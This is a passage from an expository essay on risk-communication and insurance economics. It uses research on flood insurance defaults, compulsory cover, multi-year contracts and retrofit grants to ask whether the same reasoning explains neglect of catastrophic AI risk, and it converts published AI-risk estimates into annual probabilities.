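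Even a successful campaign about jobs or children might not reduce catastrophic risk. A law could keep chatbots away from teenagers without requiring any frontier developer to show that it can control its models. Trippenbach and colleagues also have to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion on an existential threat. They say that audiences knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, people who warn of AI catastrophe might be more persuasive once they can point to smaller disasters that have happened.

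Two tests from 2026 suggest that warnings about AI can change minds quickly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans for their views before and after reading articles about AI. Most read neutral articles, which either described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", or used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The choice of words had little or no immediate effect on opinions. A separate group of 97 read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views changed substantially.

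The articles about catastrophe contained claims and arguments that the neutral ones did not, so they differed in more than framing. Changing only the wording is the closest match to framing a flood risk differently, and when Hou and colleagues did this, they found almost no effect on opinions. But they measured opinions straight after one reading session, and repeated exposure to such language could have a larger effect.

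*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of attendees before and after a March 2026 talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the public. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

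Newcomers have the most to learn, so it's reasonable that their views should change the most, but they are also the least able to spot a weak argument. No comparison group heard a talk by a sceptic, which might have shifted the same newcomers' views in the opposite direction.

### When a bigger number misleads

The cumulative formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent. River floods roughly meet these conditions, although climate change is making past records a poorer guide. AI risk meets neither, because models, safeguards and laws all change from year to year.

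If the risk changes, the chance of escaping for several years is the product of each year's chance of escape. Suppose the risk is 0.5% this year and doubles every year. Over five years it comes to

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92),

or about 15%. Someone who applied the simple formula to this year's figure would get 2.5%. If safeguards improved and the annual risk fell instead, the simple formula would give too high a number.

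The risks in different years are not independent either, because much of the uncertainty is about a single question, whether people can control very capable AI at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they can't, which would make the risk of catastrophe 10% a year, and a 90% chance that they can, which would make it zero. The risk in the first year is 1%, the same as for the flood. The simple formula gives 26% over 30 years, but the true figure is 9.6%, and it can't exceed 10% over any number of years. A campaigner who applied the formula to the first year's risk would overstate the 30-year risk nearly threefold.

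Using a longer period also helps less with AI risk, because most AI warnings already cover several years. Hubinger's 10% was for ten years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% ran to 2100. To persuade someone who finds 0.38% too small to think about, a longer forecast would have to extend beyond the end of the century.

Vivid messages are harder to create, because there are photographs of floods but none of a catastrophe caused by AI. Campaigners can describe real but smaller harms, or use fiction, which may make the danger seem fictional too. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". Their example is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, and they acknowledge that such a story leads people to think these deaths are more common than they may be.

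People can't weigh a risk they have never thought about, and a true story may get their attention when a percentage doesn't. In August 2025, when such suicides were in the news, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. But a campaigner who leaves out how often the harm occurs is relying on the audience to misjudge it. People who later learn how often it occurs may trust the next warning less, even if that warning deserves to be taken seriously.

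Vividness also helps bad warnings as much as good ones. Pictures of collapsed buildings would have made Iben Browning's earthquake prediction more frightening without making the earthquake any more likely. It is fairer to tell the story and state how common the harm is, or to give the annual risk next to the cumulative one, as Chaudhry and colleagues did. The warning is then somewhat less persuasive, but the audience can reject it when the evidence behind it is poor.

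## Default coverage and compulsory protection

A homeowner can believe every number on a flood map and still have no insurance, because buying it takes a decision. Meyer and Kunreuther call this pull of the status quo "inertia". Even with a better description of the risk, the owner still has to act. Changing the default from opt-in to opt-out makes inertia work in favour of protection, because people who do nothing are then covered unless they refuse.

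### Why a default changes what people choose

Psychologists offer several explanations for why people keep default coverage. One is that refusing it takes effort, since people have to fill in a form or at least think about the question. Another is that people may assume the insurer or the government recommends the default.

A third is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an economist who bought wine at $10 a bottle and saw it rise to $200. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. Similarly, a property owner whose policy already includes flood cover may see cancelling it as a loss, while one without cover may see the premium as the loss.

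People may also expect to regret cancelling a policy just before a flood more than never having bought one. The review *The psychology of doing nothing* treats anticipated regret as a prominent reason people avoid decisions.

If defaults work because opting out takes effort, they will lose their effect once it takes one click. But if people follow defaults as advice, they will fail when people distrust whoever set them.

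### The FloodReady study

The strongest evidence on flood insurance comes from customers who were spending their own money. The Flood Insurance Agency, a private American insurer, sold an add-on called FloodReady. For $35 a year, it paid up to $10,000 towards rebuilding a flooded house with more water-resistant materials. If a house had a 1% annual chance of a flood bad enough to use the full amount, the average payout would be $100 a year, and at a 0.35% chance it would equal the price.

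From June 2019 to February 2020, the agency included FloodReady automatically in about 30% of applications and let customers remove it. Everyone else had to add it. Region and application date, not random assignment, determined which version customers saw, so the groups could have differed in other ways. *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* (Conell-Price, 2021) therefore also uses applications from the previous year, when both regions had the opt-in version and bought FloodReady at similar rates.

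Under automatic enrolment, 32% of customers bought the add-on, compared with 10–16% under opt-in, depending on the region and period. After adjusting for region and period, *Encouraging resiliency through autoenrollment in supplemental flood insurance coverage* (Conell-Price, Kousky and Kunreuther, 2022) estimates that the default raised take-up from 12% to 32%. An earlier version of the analysis put take-up under automatic enrolment at 35%.

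Of every 100 customers, roughly 12 would have bought FloodReady anyway, 20 bought it because of the default, and 68 refused it even when it was already in their policy. This is a large effect for a change that costs almost nothing. But these customers had all decided to buy flood insurance before they saw the add-on, and $35 is a small addition to a flood premium. The study can't show whether a default would persuade someone who has no flood insurance to pay for a whole policy.

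There is some evidence from health insurance that defaults affect whether people take up a policy at all. In *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?*, Shepard and Wagner (2022) found that enrolment fell by 33% when a scheme stopped enrolling people automatically and added one extra step. The step disproportionately excluded people who were young, healthy or poor.

### Defaults and experience

Robinson, Botzen and colleagues, in *Default options and insurance demand*, tested a default for flood insurance itself, though with imaginary purchases. In February 2019 they asked 599 Dutch and 588 British homeowners to picture a new house with a 1-in-1,250 chance of flooding each year and €80,000 of likely damage. Flood cover cost €64 a year, exactly the expected loss. Half the participants had a €128 policy against fire and burglary and could add flood cover. The other half had a €192 policy against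 all three and could remove it. (The British saw equivalent amounts in pounds.)

Dutch homeowners were 17 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose flood insurance when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. Overall, 61% of them chose it, which implies about 52% under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. In Britain, 83% chose it, and the default made no overall difference.

Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference between the two countries to experience. Among the British, 39% said they had flood insurance and 9% had been flooded, while both figures were 2% among the Dutch. People who have already thought about flood insurance, or have needed it, are more likely to have a firm opinion that a default won't change. Within Britain, the default did raise purchases among highly risk-averse people and among those who reported neither a flood nor a flood policy. High demand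 without the default may also have mattered, since a default can add few purchases where most people want the cover anyway.

British homeowners who had been flooded were less likely than others to keep the cover when it was included by default. They may have resented insurance because their premiums rose after the flood. This result is based on only about 53 people, split between the two versions of the question.

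The survey also helps distinguish between explanations for default effects. Everyone had to answer yes or no and saw the price with and without flood cover, so the default saved nobody any effort. Dutch participants who had flood cover by default expected more regret if they went without it and were less likely to call it too expensive. These attitudes accounted for 34–37% of the default's effect. But the researchers asked about these attitudes after the insurance question, so some people may have been justifying the answer they had just given.

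Homeowners in Quebec and British Columbia took part in a similar experiment on earthquake insurance. Each considered one of three plans: the private insurance then on sale, a private plan with a high deductible, or a proposed pool run jointly by government and insurers. According to Wharton Risk Center's *Choice Architecture and Insurance*, homeowners were more than 1.6 times as likely to buy the same plan under opt-out as under opt-in. If 20% would buy a plan under opt-in, then at least 32% would buy it under opt-out if that ratio compares probabilities, or about 29% if it compares odds. Offering a plan people liked better had a larger effect than changing the default. The joint pool raised the likelihood of buying by 151% over the existing private plan.

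### How much a default is worth

Public Safety Canada's *Study of Homeowner Willingness to Pay for Flood Insurance* (2024) compares a default with a price cut. The survey asked homeowners to imagine a 50% chance of at least one flood in the next ten years, or about 6.7% a year. About 1,000 people saw the opt-in version and another 1,000 saw the opt-out version.

| Annual premium | Would buy under opt-in | Would keep under opt-out |
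|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 85% | 91% |
| $3,000 | 62% | 78% |
| $5,000 | 48% | 69% |
| $7,000 | 45% | 63% |
| $9,000 | 29% | 49% |
| $11,000 | 20% | 42% |
| $13,000 | 12% | 32% |

In this survey, as many people would keep a $7,000 policy they already had by default as would choose to buy one at $3,000, so the default increased sales as much as a price cut of $4,000 a year. Part of this effect may have come from telling people that anyone who opted out would get no government aid. The choices were also hypothetical, and it is easier to accept a $7,000 premium in a ten-minute survey than to pay it.

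The default had its largest proportional effect on the most expensive policies. It raised take-up by 6 percentage points for policies priced at $1,000 and by 20 points for those at $13,000. An insurer could therefore use a default to sell cover that is poor value, and the homeowners most influenced by the default, those with no experience of flood insurance, would be the least able to judge the cover's value.

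A default can't replace awareness of the risk. Public Safety Canada notes that in an earlier phase of the research, no homeowner who had been told their risk was low would pay $1,000 a year.

### The car insurance precedent

Research on insurance defaults began with car insurance. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both changed their laws to let drivers choose between a policy that kept the right to sue for pain and suffering after an accident and a cheaper one that didn't. The default policy excluded this right in New Jersey and included it in Pennsylvania, and a larger share of drivers paid for it in Pennsylvania. In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) used insurance markets to argue that the framing effects they found in hypothetical choices also occur in real ones.

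Pennsylvanians had a good reason to switch. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, the state's 1990 law cut premiums by 10% for drivers who kept the right and 22% for those who gave it up, a difference of $60 a year on a $500 policy. Drivers who made no choice kept the right, so they paid the higher premium.

Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the FloodReady study. It does show that a default can affect a compulsory purchase that people make every year.

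### Cover that comes with ordinary home insurance

Like Britain, many countries build flood cover into other policies. Robinson and Botzen (2023), in *Can we nudge insurance demand by bundling natural disaster risks*, report that France, Portugal, Switzerland and Iceland combine it with cover for other natural hazards, Belgium and Denmark with fire insurance, and Spain with general building and household insurance.

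Bundling several risks into one policy could in theory overcome a threshold of concern. In Robinson and Botzen's survey, the annual chance was 0.08% for a flood, 0.05% for a fire and 1% for a burglary. The chance of at least one happening is about 1.1%, so someone who ignores risks below 1% would ignore the flood but might consider a policy covering all three. In Paul Slovic's urn experiments of the 1970s, people spent 30% more on a single policy against a likely and an unlikely loss than on separate policies against each.

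Homeowners did not behave that way when Robinson and Botzen asked 597 of them for the most they would pay to insure against each of three risks separately and against all three in a bundle. The British offered significantly more in total for the separate policies than for the bundle, while the Dutch showed no significant difference. Among people who would not pay a fair price for flood insurance alone, only 27 of 148 in the Netherlands and 8 of 99 in Britain would have paid a fair price for the bundle.

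British insurers include flood damage automatically, and mortgage lenders require insurance, so a preference for bundles probably explains little of Britain's near-universal flood cover. Only 39% of British owners reported having flood cover in the default survey, which suggests that many don't know they have it.

Private insurers find earthquake risk harder to pool because one earthquake can produce claims from a whole city at once. Governments often share the risk. Japan has a government-backed pool that reinsures home earthquake policies, and New Zealand provides state-backed cover, according to Insurance Business' *Canadian insurers press Ottawa on TRIA-style quake backstop*.

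California chose a weaker rule. Insurers must offer earthquake cover to anyone who buys a home policy, but nobody has to accept it. According to a 1992 Cato Institute article, agents were reluctant to promote the cover because insurers feared that a catastrophic earthquake would bankrupt them. The default is still to have no earthquake cover, and few Californians accept the offer.

High take-up does not always mean insurance covers most of the risk. By 2023 about 10 million of Canada's 15 million homes had flood cover, but nearly all of the insured homes faced little flood risk. Public Safety Canada estimates that they account for only 5–10% of expected residential flood damage.

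### Requiring people to buy

Kunreuther (2018) recounts in *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program* that few owners bought subsidised flood insurance in the first five years of the US federal programme. In 1973, after persuasion had failed, Congress made the insurance compulsory for owners in mapped high-risk zones whose mortgages come from federally backed or regulated lenders.

GAO's estimate that 43% of properties in these zones have flood insurance includes owners without a qualifying mortgage, who are exempt from the law. The figure therefore doesn't measure compliance, though it is sometimes cited as proof that borrowers ignore the law. Suppose 60 of every 100 properties have a qualifying mortgage. If all 43 insured properties were among them, 72% of borrowers would be complying. If a fifth of the exempt owners also had insurance, they would account for 8 of the 43 insured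 properties, leaving 35 of the 60 borrowers, or 58%, in compliance. In both cases, many borrowers would lack the insurance they are required to have.

The American requirement is easier to evade than the British one because flood insurance is a separate policy. An owner can drop it after the loan begins, and the lender then has to notice that it is gone. A British lender that checks for home insurance has usually checked for flood cover too. A policy that ran for several years would give American owners fewer chances to drop it.

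Compulsory protection may be less unpopular than politicians fear. In a Canadian survey described in *Public Attitudes Toward Policy Instruments for Flood Risk Management*, 80% of participants thought homeowners in designated flood areas should have to buy flood insurance, and only 5% wanted it to be voluntary. Most participants, though, presumably expected other people to pay for it. *Designing Flood Insurance to Maximize Public Benefits in High‐Risk Areas* predicts political opposition to a rule that covered everyone, because most Canadian properties face low or moderate risk. The provinces regulate insurers and are unlikely to all adopt the same rule.

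### Building codes

A building code makes physical protection compulsory, for example by requiring new houses in a flood zone to stand above the expected water level. The owner has nothing to renew and can't drop the protection after ten dry years, so a code avoids the problems of inertia, short horizons and fading memories.

Compulsory protection also works on people who don't want to protect themselves. A default is little use against those who gain by leaving others in danger, such as the firms beside the town in the earlier example or frontier developers in a race, because they will opt out.

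The savings can be large. Horn reported to Congress that federal grants save $6 for every dollar spent, but that figure is only a rough guide to what building codes save. Officials can give grants to the houses that would benefit most, whereas a code also raises the cost of houses that will never flood.

Building codes also reduce risk slowly because they usually apply only to new buildings. If a town replaces 1% of its houses each year, only about 18% will meet a new code after 20 years. The older houses, which may be the most exposed, stay as they are.

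Governments can also forbid building in the most dangerous places. Public Safety Canada reports that the 1% of Canadian homes at extreme risk account for 34% of the country's annual flood damage. In its survey, 59% of homeowners strongly agreed with banning new construction where the chance of a flood over ten years exceeds 10%, and about 5% disagreed. According to the survey's summary, moving or raising houses at extreme risk may be better than insuring them.

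### Paying for cover one did not choose

The most obvious objection to automatic cover is that people end up paying for something they never chose. Defenders reply that anyone can opt out, and the FloodReady customers show that many will, but people can only opt out of cover they notice. More than half of British homeowners don't report the flood cover they almost certainly have, so few of those homeowners can have decided it was worth the price. A fairer design would make cover the default only at addresses where the risk justifies it, and show its price separately on the bill.

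Compulsion needs a stronger defence, and the usual one is that it prevents adverse selection, in which the people keenest to buy insurance are also the most expensive to insure. Suppose ten houses each have an expected loss of $200 a year and ten others have one of $1,000. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium must charge $600 to cover its claims. If the low-risk owners will pay no more than $250, they leave, and the premium rises to $1,000. Requiring everyone to buy keeps it at $600, but each low-risk owner then pays $400 a year towards other people's losses.

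Homeowners may object to that. When Public Safety Canada asked whether Canadians should each pay $45 a year to help rebuild flooded homes, 30% agreed and 47% disagreed.

Charging each owner according to risk removes the subsidy, but it makes insurance expensive for people in dangerous places. FEMA has moved towards this kind of pricing for flood insurance. Jesse Gourevitch, Max Snyder and Carolyn Kousky found, in a study summarised by the Environmental Defense Fund, that the new prices reflected risk better but reduced coverage. They recommend help for low-income households. Wagner (2023) notes that the programme's administrators also expected some relatively low-risk owners to leave as prices rose, which is another case of adverse selection.

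Premiums that don't match the risk can also encourage people to build in dangerous places. In the example above, suppose a family would pay an extra $500 a year to live by the river, where expected flood damage is $800 a year higher. If everyone pays the same $600 premium, the family builds by the river, and society loses $300 a year. If premiums match the risk, the family would have to pay the extra $800, so it builds elsewhere. The federal programme charged risk-based premiums for houses built after it mapped an area, while older houses kept their discounts.

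Koeppl (2026) combines several of these answers in a proposal for Canada. Insurance contracts would cover all large natural disasters by default, so that every region would have something to gain. Owners could opt out, but might then have to give up federal disaster relief. Koeppl also wants owners to keep an incentive to reduce their exposure, and this incentive is strongest when premiums reflect risk.

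The weak point of default coverage is the threat to withhold relief from owners who opt out. If Berger and colleagues are right that governments can't refuse aid after a disaster, some owners will opt out and expect help anyway. To make the threat work, a government would have to publicly refuse aid to flooded families, even though voters reward relief.

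## Long-term contracts, loans and grants

Default coverage protects an owner only until the next renewal, and many Americans drop flood insurance after a year or two without a flood. A multi-year contract fixes the price and terms for several years, so the owner doesn't have to decide each year whether to renew. Of the federal flood policies of 2001, 29% lasted five years. If they had been five-year contracts, up to about 43% could have lasted that long, assuming the same people had been willing to sign them. The rest would still have ended because the owners moved.

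### Insurance for several years

A fixed price also protects the buyer from an increase after a disaster. Suppose a one-year hurricane policy costs $500. If a hurricane strikes this year, which has a 10% chance, the insurer will charge $700 next year; otherwise the price will stay at $500. Two one-year policies then cost an average of $500 + $520, or $1,020. A two-year policy at $510 a year also costs $1,020, but the buyer knows both payments in advance.

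Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Demand for fixed-price multi-year contracts*, tested this kind of choice in an online game with real money. Players owned property that a hurricane could damage in either of two periods. When premiums for both contracts equalled average losses, more than five times as many players chose the two-period contract as the one-period contract. Demand for the two-period contract stayed high when only it carried a surcharge of 5% or 10%. In the example above, a 10% surcharge would raise the price of the two-year policy to $561 a year.

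Longer contracts may also attract people who would otherwise go uninsured. *Single-Year and Multi-year Insurance Policies in a Competitive Market* (Kleindorfer, Kunreuther and Ou-Yang, 2012) cites an earlier version of this work in which about 62% of players bought insurance when offered only a fairly priced one-year policy. When a two-year policy with a 5% surcharge was also on sale, 73% bought one or the other. Some of that increase may come from having more options, since someone who chose at random would insure half the time with one policy on offer and two thirds of the time with two.

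The game had only two periods, so it can't show whether homeowners would commit for five or ten years, or how they would feel after paying eight premiums without a claim. Few insurers sell multi-year home policies, so there is little evidence from real purchases either. The closest comparison is life insurance, where many buyers choose a premium fixed for five, ten or 20 years, even though it costs more in total, on average, than a series of one-year policies.

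### Why insurers hesitate

Life insurers can offer fixed prices because their customers mostly die independently of one another, whereas one hurricane can damage thousands of houses. A home insurer has to hold capital to cover such losses or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and can become more expensive after a disaster. If its policies are annual, it can respond by raising premiums or dropping customers, but it can't do either under multi-year contracts. Many insurers took these steps on the Gulf Coast after the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, and the owners they dropped typically had to accept higher prices and deductibles elsewhere.

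Kleindorfer and colleagues modelled a two-period market with 1,000 homeowners, in which the cost of reinsurance rises or falls by 20% before the second period. In their main example, 580 homeowners buy the two-period contract, 220 buy a one-period policy and 200 buy nothing at first. The insurer with two-period contracts loses nearly 3% of its second-period revenue if reinsurance becomes more expensive, and gains about as much if it becomes cheaper, provided its customers stay.

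Homeowners may leave a long-term contract when reinsurance gets cheaper, because one-period policies get cheaper too. To keep them, the insurer needs a cancellation fee at least equal to the price difference minus the cost of switching. In the example, the fixed price is 40,705, the new one-period price is 39,530 and switching costs 100, so the fee must be at least 1,075, or about 2.6% of a year's premium. A homeowner who thinks the policy is a waste of money would probably cancel despite the fee.

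Small changes in cost greatly affect demand in this model. If selling one long contract halves the insurer's marketing costs per period, all 1,000 homeowners choose it. If losses at different houses are more closely correlated (0.8 instead of 0.5), only 90 choose it, and most homeowners buy no insurance. Real demand would probably change less. The model's homeowners dislike risk almost equally, so a small price change affects hundreds of them at once.

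The model assumes that the risk stays the same. Suppose instead that a house's expected loss is $750 this year and grows by 3% a year as the climate changes. To break even over ten years, ignoring interest, the insurer must charge about $860 a year from the start, 15% more than a competitor can charge for a one-year policy. If the risk grows by 5% a year instead, the insurer loses an average of about $83 a year on each house. The model also assumes that competition sets prices, but American states regulate home insurance premiums. An insurer that expects a regulator to reject the extra 15% has no reason to offer the contract.

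### Spreading the cost with a loan

A stronger roof or foundation needs no renewal, but the owner has to pay for it at the start. Kunreuther and Pauly (2018), in *Behavioral Economics of Multiperiod Insurance Purchasing Behavior*, recommend long-term loans to overcome short horizons. For a loan of C at interest rate r over n years, the yearly payment is

C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)).

The $2,000 earthquake retrofit described earlier reduces expected damage by $300 a year. A ten-year loan for it at 7% interest costs $285 a year. If the insurer lowers the premium by the full $300, the owner gains $15 a year from the start. A 20-year loan at the same rate lowers the payment to $189 a year and raises the gain to $111. An owner who looks only three years ahead would refuse to pay $2,000 upfront but has no reason to refuse the loan.

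Insurance discounts can be large enough for this to work. Californians who bolt their house to its foundation can get up to 25% off an earthquake policy from the California Earthquake Authority, according to the City of Palo Alto's *Earthquake Brace and Bolt Program Registration in Now Open*. On the state's average premium of $1,440, the full discount would be $360 a year. But only about 15% of California homeowners policies include earthquake cover, and homeowners without it would get no discount to offset the loan payments.

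Loans for wind-resistant roofs in Alabama are harder to repay from insurance discounts. The state requires insurers to give discounts to houses that meet a standard called Fortified, which the insurance industry's research institute developed. A Fortified roof costs about $13,000 under the state's grant programme, so a 20-year loan at 7% would cost about $1,227 a year. The discount for a new Fortified roof is 35% of the part of the premium that covers wind. Owners of ordinary houses near the coast paid an average of $2,135 for their entire policy in 2020, and even 35% of the whole premium would be only $747.

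The finances are much better for an owner whose roof needs replacing anyway, because the standard adds an estimated 6–16% to the cost, or at most about $1,800 of the $13,000. A 20-year loan for $1,800 costs about $170 a year, which the discount covers if the wind part of the premium is at least $486. After five years the required discount drops to 20%, so the wind part would then have to be at least $850.

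Congress has put $500 million into a revolving fund. States lend the money at low interest for protective work and use the repayments to make new loans. FEMA chose eight states' applications for the first year and 12 for the second, but it is unclear how much of the money the agency has committed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* (2026). The arithmetic shows that a loan can make protection affordable, but owners may still be unwilling to take on debt to get it.

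### Grants for stronger houses

California's Earthquake Brace + Bolt programme offers grants of up to $3,000 to bolt older houses to their foundations and brace the walls beneath them. It had reached more than 15,000 houses by 2021 and about 36,500 by February 2026, according to the California Residential Mitigation Program's *Governing Board Teleconference Meeting Minutes* (2026). More than 37,000 homeowners registered in two campaigns during 2025, which suggests that a grant can get people to act on a risk that few of them insure against. But registering is free, and some of those homeowners will never do the work.

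Since 2022 the programme has also paid larger grants to owners who can't afford the rest of the bill, and these account for about a tenth of its retrofits. Its director told the board that a study with a professor at UCLA had found more retrofitting after the programme began, including in communities with more Black and Spanish-speaking residents. The programme's totals show how many houses were retrofitted but don't measure how much damage was averted.

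Alabama has better evidence on damage. Its grant programme, Strengthen Alabama Homes, has paid up to $10,000 per Fortified roof since 2016, using taxes and fees paid by the insurance industry. Houses at the Gold level also have stronger doors, windows and connections between roof, walls and foundation. Hurricane Sally, which struck the state's coast in September 2020, was the first hurricane to hit a large number of Fortified houses. In *Performance of IBHS FORTIFIED Home Construction in Hurricane Sally* (2025), the Alabama Department of Insurance and the Center for Risk and Insurance Research compare insurance claims from the area.

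| Type of house | Houses | Share with a paid claim | Average payout per insured house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 25,093 | 26% | $5,522 |
| Fortified Roof | 1,705 | 12% | $2,100 |
| Fortified Gold | 5,712 | 8% | $1,259 |

The state agency behind the study also runs the grant programme, but 86 insurers supplied the data. The houses did not all face the same weather, so the researchers also compared each Fortified house with the nearest unfortified one within a quarter of a mile, leaving out damage from falling trees. Fortified construction reduced the number of claims by 55–74%, depending on the method and the type of house.

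The researchers have not yet accounted for the age of the roof. Fortified roofs are usually fairly new, and any new roof should survive a storm better than an old one. One comparison suggests that newness is not the whole explanation. Several towns had adopted building codes nearly identical to the Fortified standard, and houses built or reroofed under those codes did better than conventional ones. Houses with an official Fortified Roof designation did at least 50% better than the houses under those codes, probably because an independent inspector checks every part of a Fortified roof, while a town's inspector may not see every detail.

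The study estimates that Fortified roofs on all the conventional houses would have saved insurers $99.9 million and owners $32.6 million in deductibles. That is about $5,280 a house, which is probably a little high because falling trees caused 46% of all claims. If a storm like Sally hit once every 20 years, a Fortified roof would save about $264 a year. That is more than the $170 a year it costs to upgrade a roof that already needs replacing, but far less than the $1,227 a year for replacing a sound one. Avoiding damage from smaller storms and the disruption of losing a home would add to the savings. Owners may also gain at resale, since buyers pay about 7% more for Fortified houses than for similar ones.

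### What a protected house costs

The California Earthquake Authority's *Earthquake Multi-Unit Retrofit (EMR) Program Opens Registration* (2026) reports that California funded 6,811 retrofits in 2025. The state's retrofit programmes paid homeowners $23.4 million that year, or about $3,400 a house. Alabama had paid nearly $86 million for 8,700 roofs by November 2024, or about $9,900 each. Powell's *Resilience in Alabama* (2025) reports that the state's total had reached $100 million and more than 10,000 grants by November 2025. California's retrofits protect against earthquakes and Alabama's roofs against hurricanes, so these figures don't show which state gets better value.

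They also leave out people who would have done the work without a grant. The true cost of each additional protected house depends heavily on how many of them there are:

| Recipients who would have acted anyway | California, cost per additional house | Alabama, cost per additional house |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,400 | $9,900 |
| Half | $6,900 | $19,800 |
| Four in five | $17,200 | $49,400 |

Alabama's officials argue that their grants had a wider effect. Alabama Department of Insurance's *Fortified homes performed better during Hurricane Sally than traditional construction, study shows* (2025) attributes 83% of the state's roughly 51,000 Fortified houses to the private market. The grants gave roofers and inspectors a reason to learn the standard, and that may have helped other owners adopt it. If all of these houses existed because of the grants, the grants would have cost only about $1,700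 per house. But Alabama has also required insurance discounts since 2009, and many coastal towns changed their building codes before the first grant, so the grants can't account for all of the houses.

### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

Many of these programmes depend on federal money, which became much less reliable in 2025. Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), the largest competitive federal programme for protective work before disasters, offered $4.8 billion over its first four rounds, and applicants asked for $15.7 billion. Local governments evidently wanted protection when the federal government would pay most of the cost.

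FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending BRIC. Twenty states sued, and in December a judge ruled the termination unlawful. After a further court order in March 2026, FEMA invited applications for $1 billion, including $757 million for a national competition (FEMA, 2026). *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that by the end of March 2026 the agency had committed only $1 billion of the $4.6 billion it had awarded in the first four rounds.

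The largest source of federal mitigation money is funding that states usually receive after a disaster. When BRIC resumed, President Trump had also gone a year without approving a request for this funding, according to PBS's *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*. California lost BRIC money for strengthening apartment buildings and applied for $32 million from another federal programme to replace it.

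FEMA had resumed some funding by late October 2026, when it offered $400 million for reducing flood damage and awarded nearly $900 million in recovery and mitigation grants (Lawrence, 2026, *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*). But it was still behind on approving flood, earthquake and fire projects in Southern California, according to *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* (CBS News, 2026). A levee takes years to plan and build, and a town has little reason to start one if the federal government may cancel its share of the funding halfway through.

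### When insurance prices rise

Grants make protection cheaper for some owners, but FEMA's switch to risk-based premiums has made flood insurance more expensive for many others. The new prices applied to new policies from October 2021 and to renewals from April 2022. In the median zip code, the full risk-based price was 63% above what policyholders paid in September 2022.

Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky (2025), in *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake*, divided zip codes into four groups according to how much prices were due to rise. They then compared the three groups with larger increases with the one where prices were due to rise by no more than 8%. By October 2024 the number of policies had fallen in all three, relative to that group:

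| Eventual price increase | New policies | Existing policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8–34% | −11% | −5% |
| 34–94% | −24% | −9% |
| More than 94% | −39% | −13% |

The smaller drop among existing customers may reflect limits on price increases, and not necessarily greater loyalty. Most of them can be charged no more than 18% extra each year, so a policy due to double in price had gone up by at most 64% after three renewals. The number of existing customers was still falling when the study ended.

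Some customers may have switched to private insurers. Between December 2021 and December 2023, the federal programme lost 224,000 residential policies and private insurers gained 75,000. Even if every new private customer had come from the federal programme, switching would explain only about a third of the loss.

Price matters, but most people don't respond to it strongly. In the middle group, each 1% increase in price reduced new policies by 0.26% to 0.71%. If homeowners reacted the same way to a multi-year contract, a 10% surcharge would deter only about 3–7% of buyers, which is consistent with the steady demand in Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan's game.

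A weak response to price also makes general subsidies expensive. Suppose 100 owners buy a $1,000 policy, and a 10% discount persuades five more to buy one. The government then pays $100 for each of 105 policies, a total of $10,500, or $2,100 per additional policy. If it could identify those five people in advance, it could give them free insurance for less than half as much.

Household income is a rough guide to which households are most sensitive to price. In the zip codes with the largest price increases, new policies fell by 60% in the poorest quarter of areas and by 32% in the richest. If poorer households respond as strongly to discounts as they do to price rises, limiting the discount to them would let the government insure more homes that would otherwise go uninsured, for the same money.

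## Does the disaster explanation fit AI?

Anyone who thinks people neglect warnings about AI for the same reasons they go without flood insurance is making four claims:

1. Catastrophic AI risk is a low-probability catastrophe.
2. Governments and companies invest too little in protection against it.
3. They do so because of the mechanisms that disaster researchers have found.
4. The differences between AI and natural hazards do not spoil the comparison.

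The explanation depends on all four claims. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. But each claim can also be partly true.

### How unlikely is the catastrophe?

A low-probability catastrophe is unlikely in any one year, but most estimates of AI risk cover a longer period, so the table below converts several of them to annual probabilities. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates as a starting point. The last row only illustrates what Paul Christiano might mean by a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years.

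| Source of estimate | Stated chance | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% in 100 years | 0.11% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | at least 10% in 10 years | at least 1.05% |
| Illustration of "high risk" | 30% in 3 years | 11% |

The conversion wrongly assumes that AI risk is the same every year, so it allows only a rough comparison with floods. Even Hubinger's estimate, which is about the same as the flood risk at the edge of an American high-risk zone, fits the definition, but a risk of 11% a year does not.

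Ord's figure is also out of date. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2120 at 50%, and the chance that such AI would then destroy humanity's long-term potential at 20%, which together give a 10% risk. After the progress of the past two years, 50% looks much too low. Raising it to 95% and keeping the 20% would give a 19% risk.

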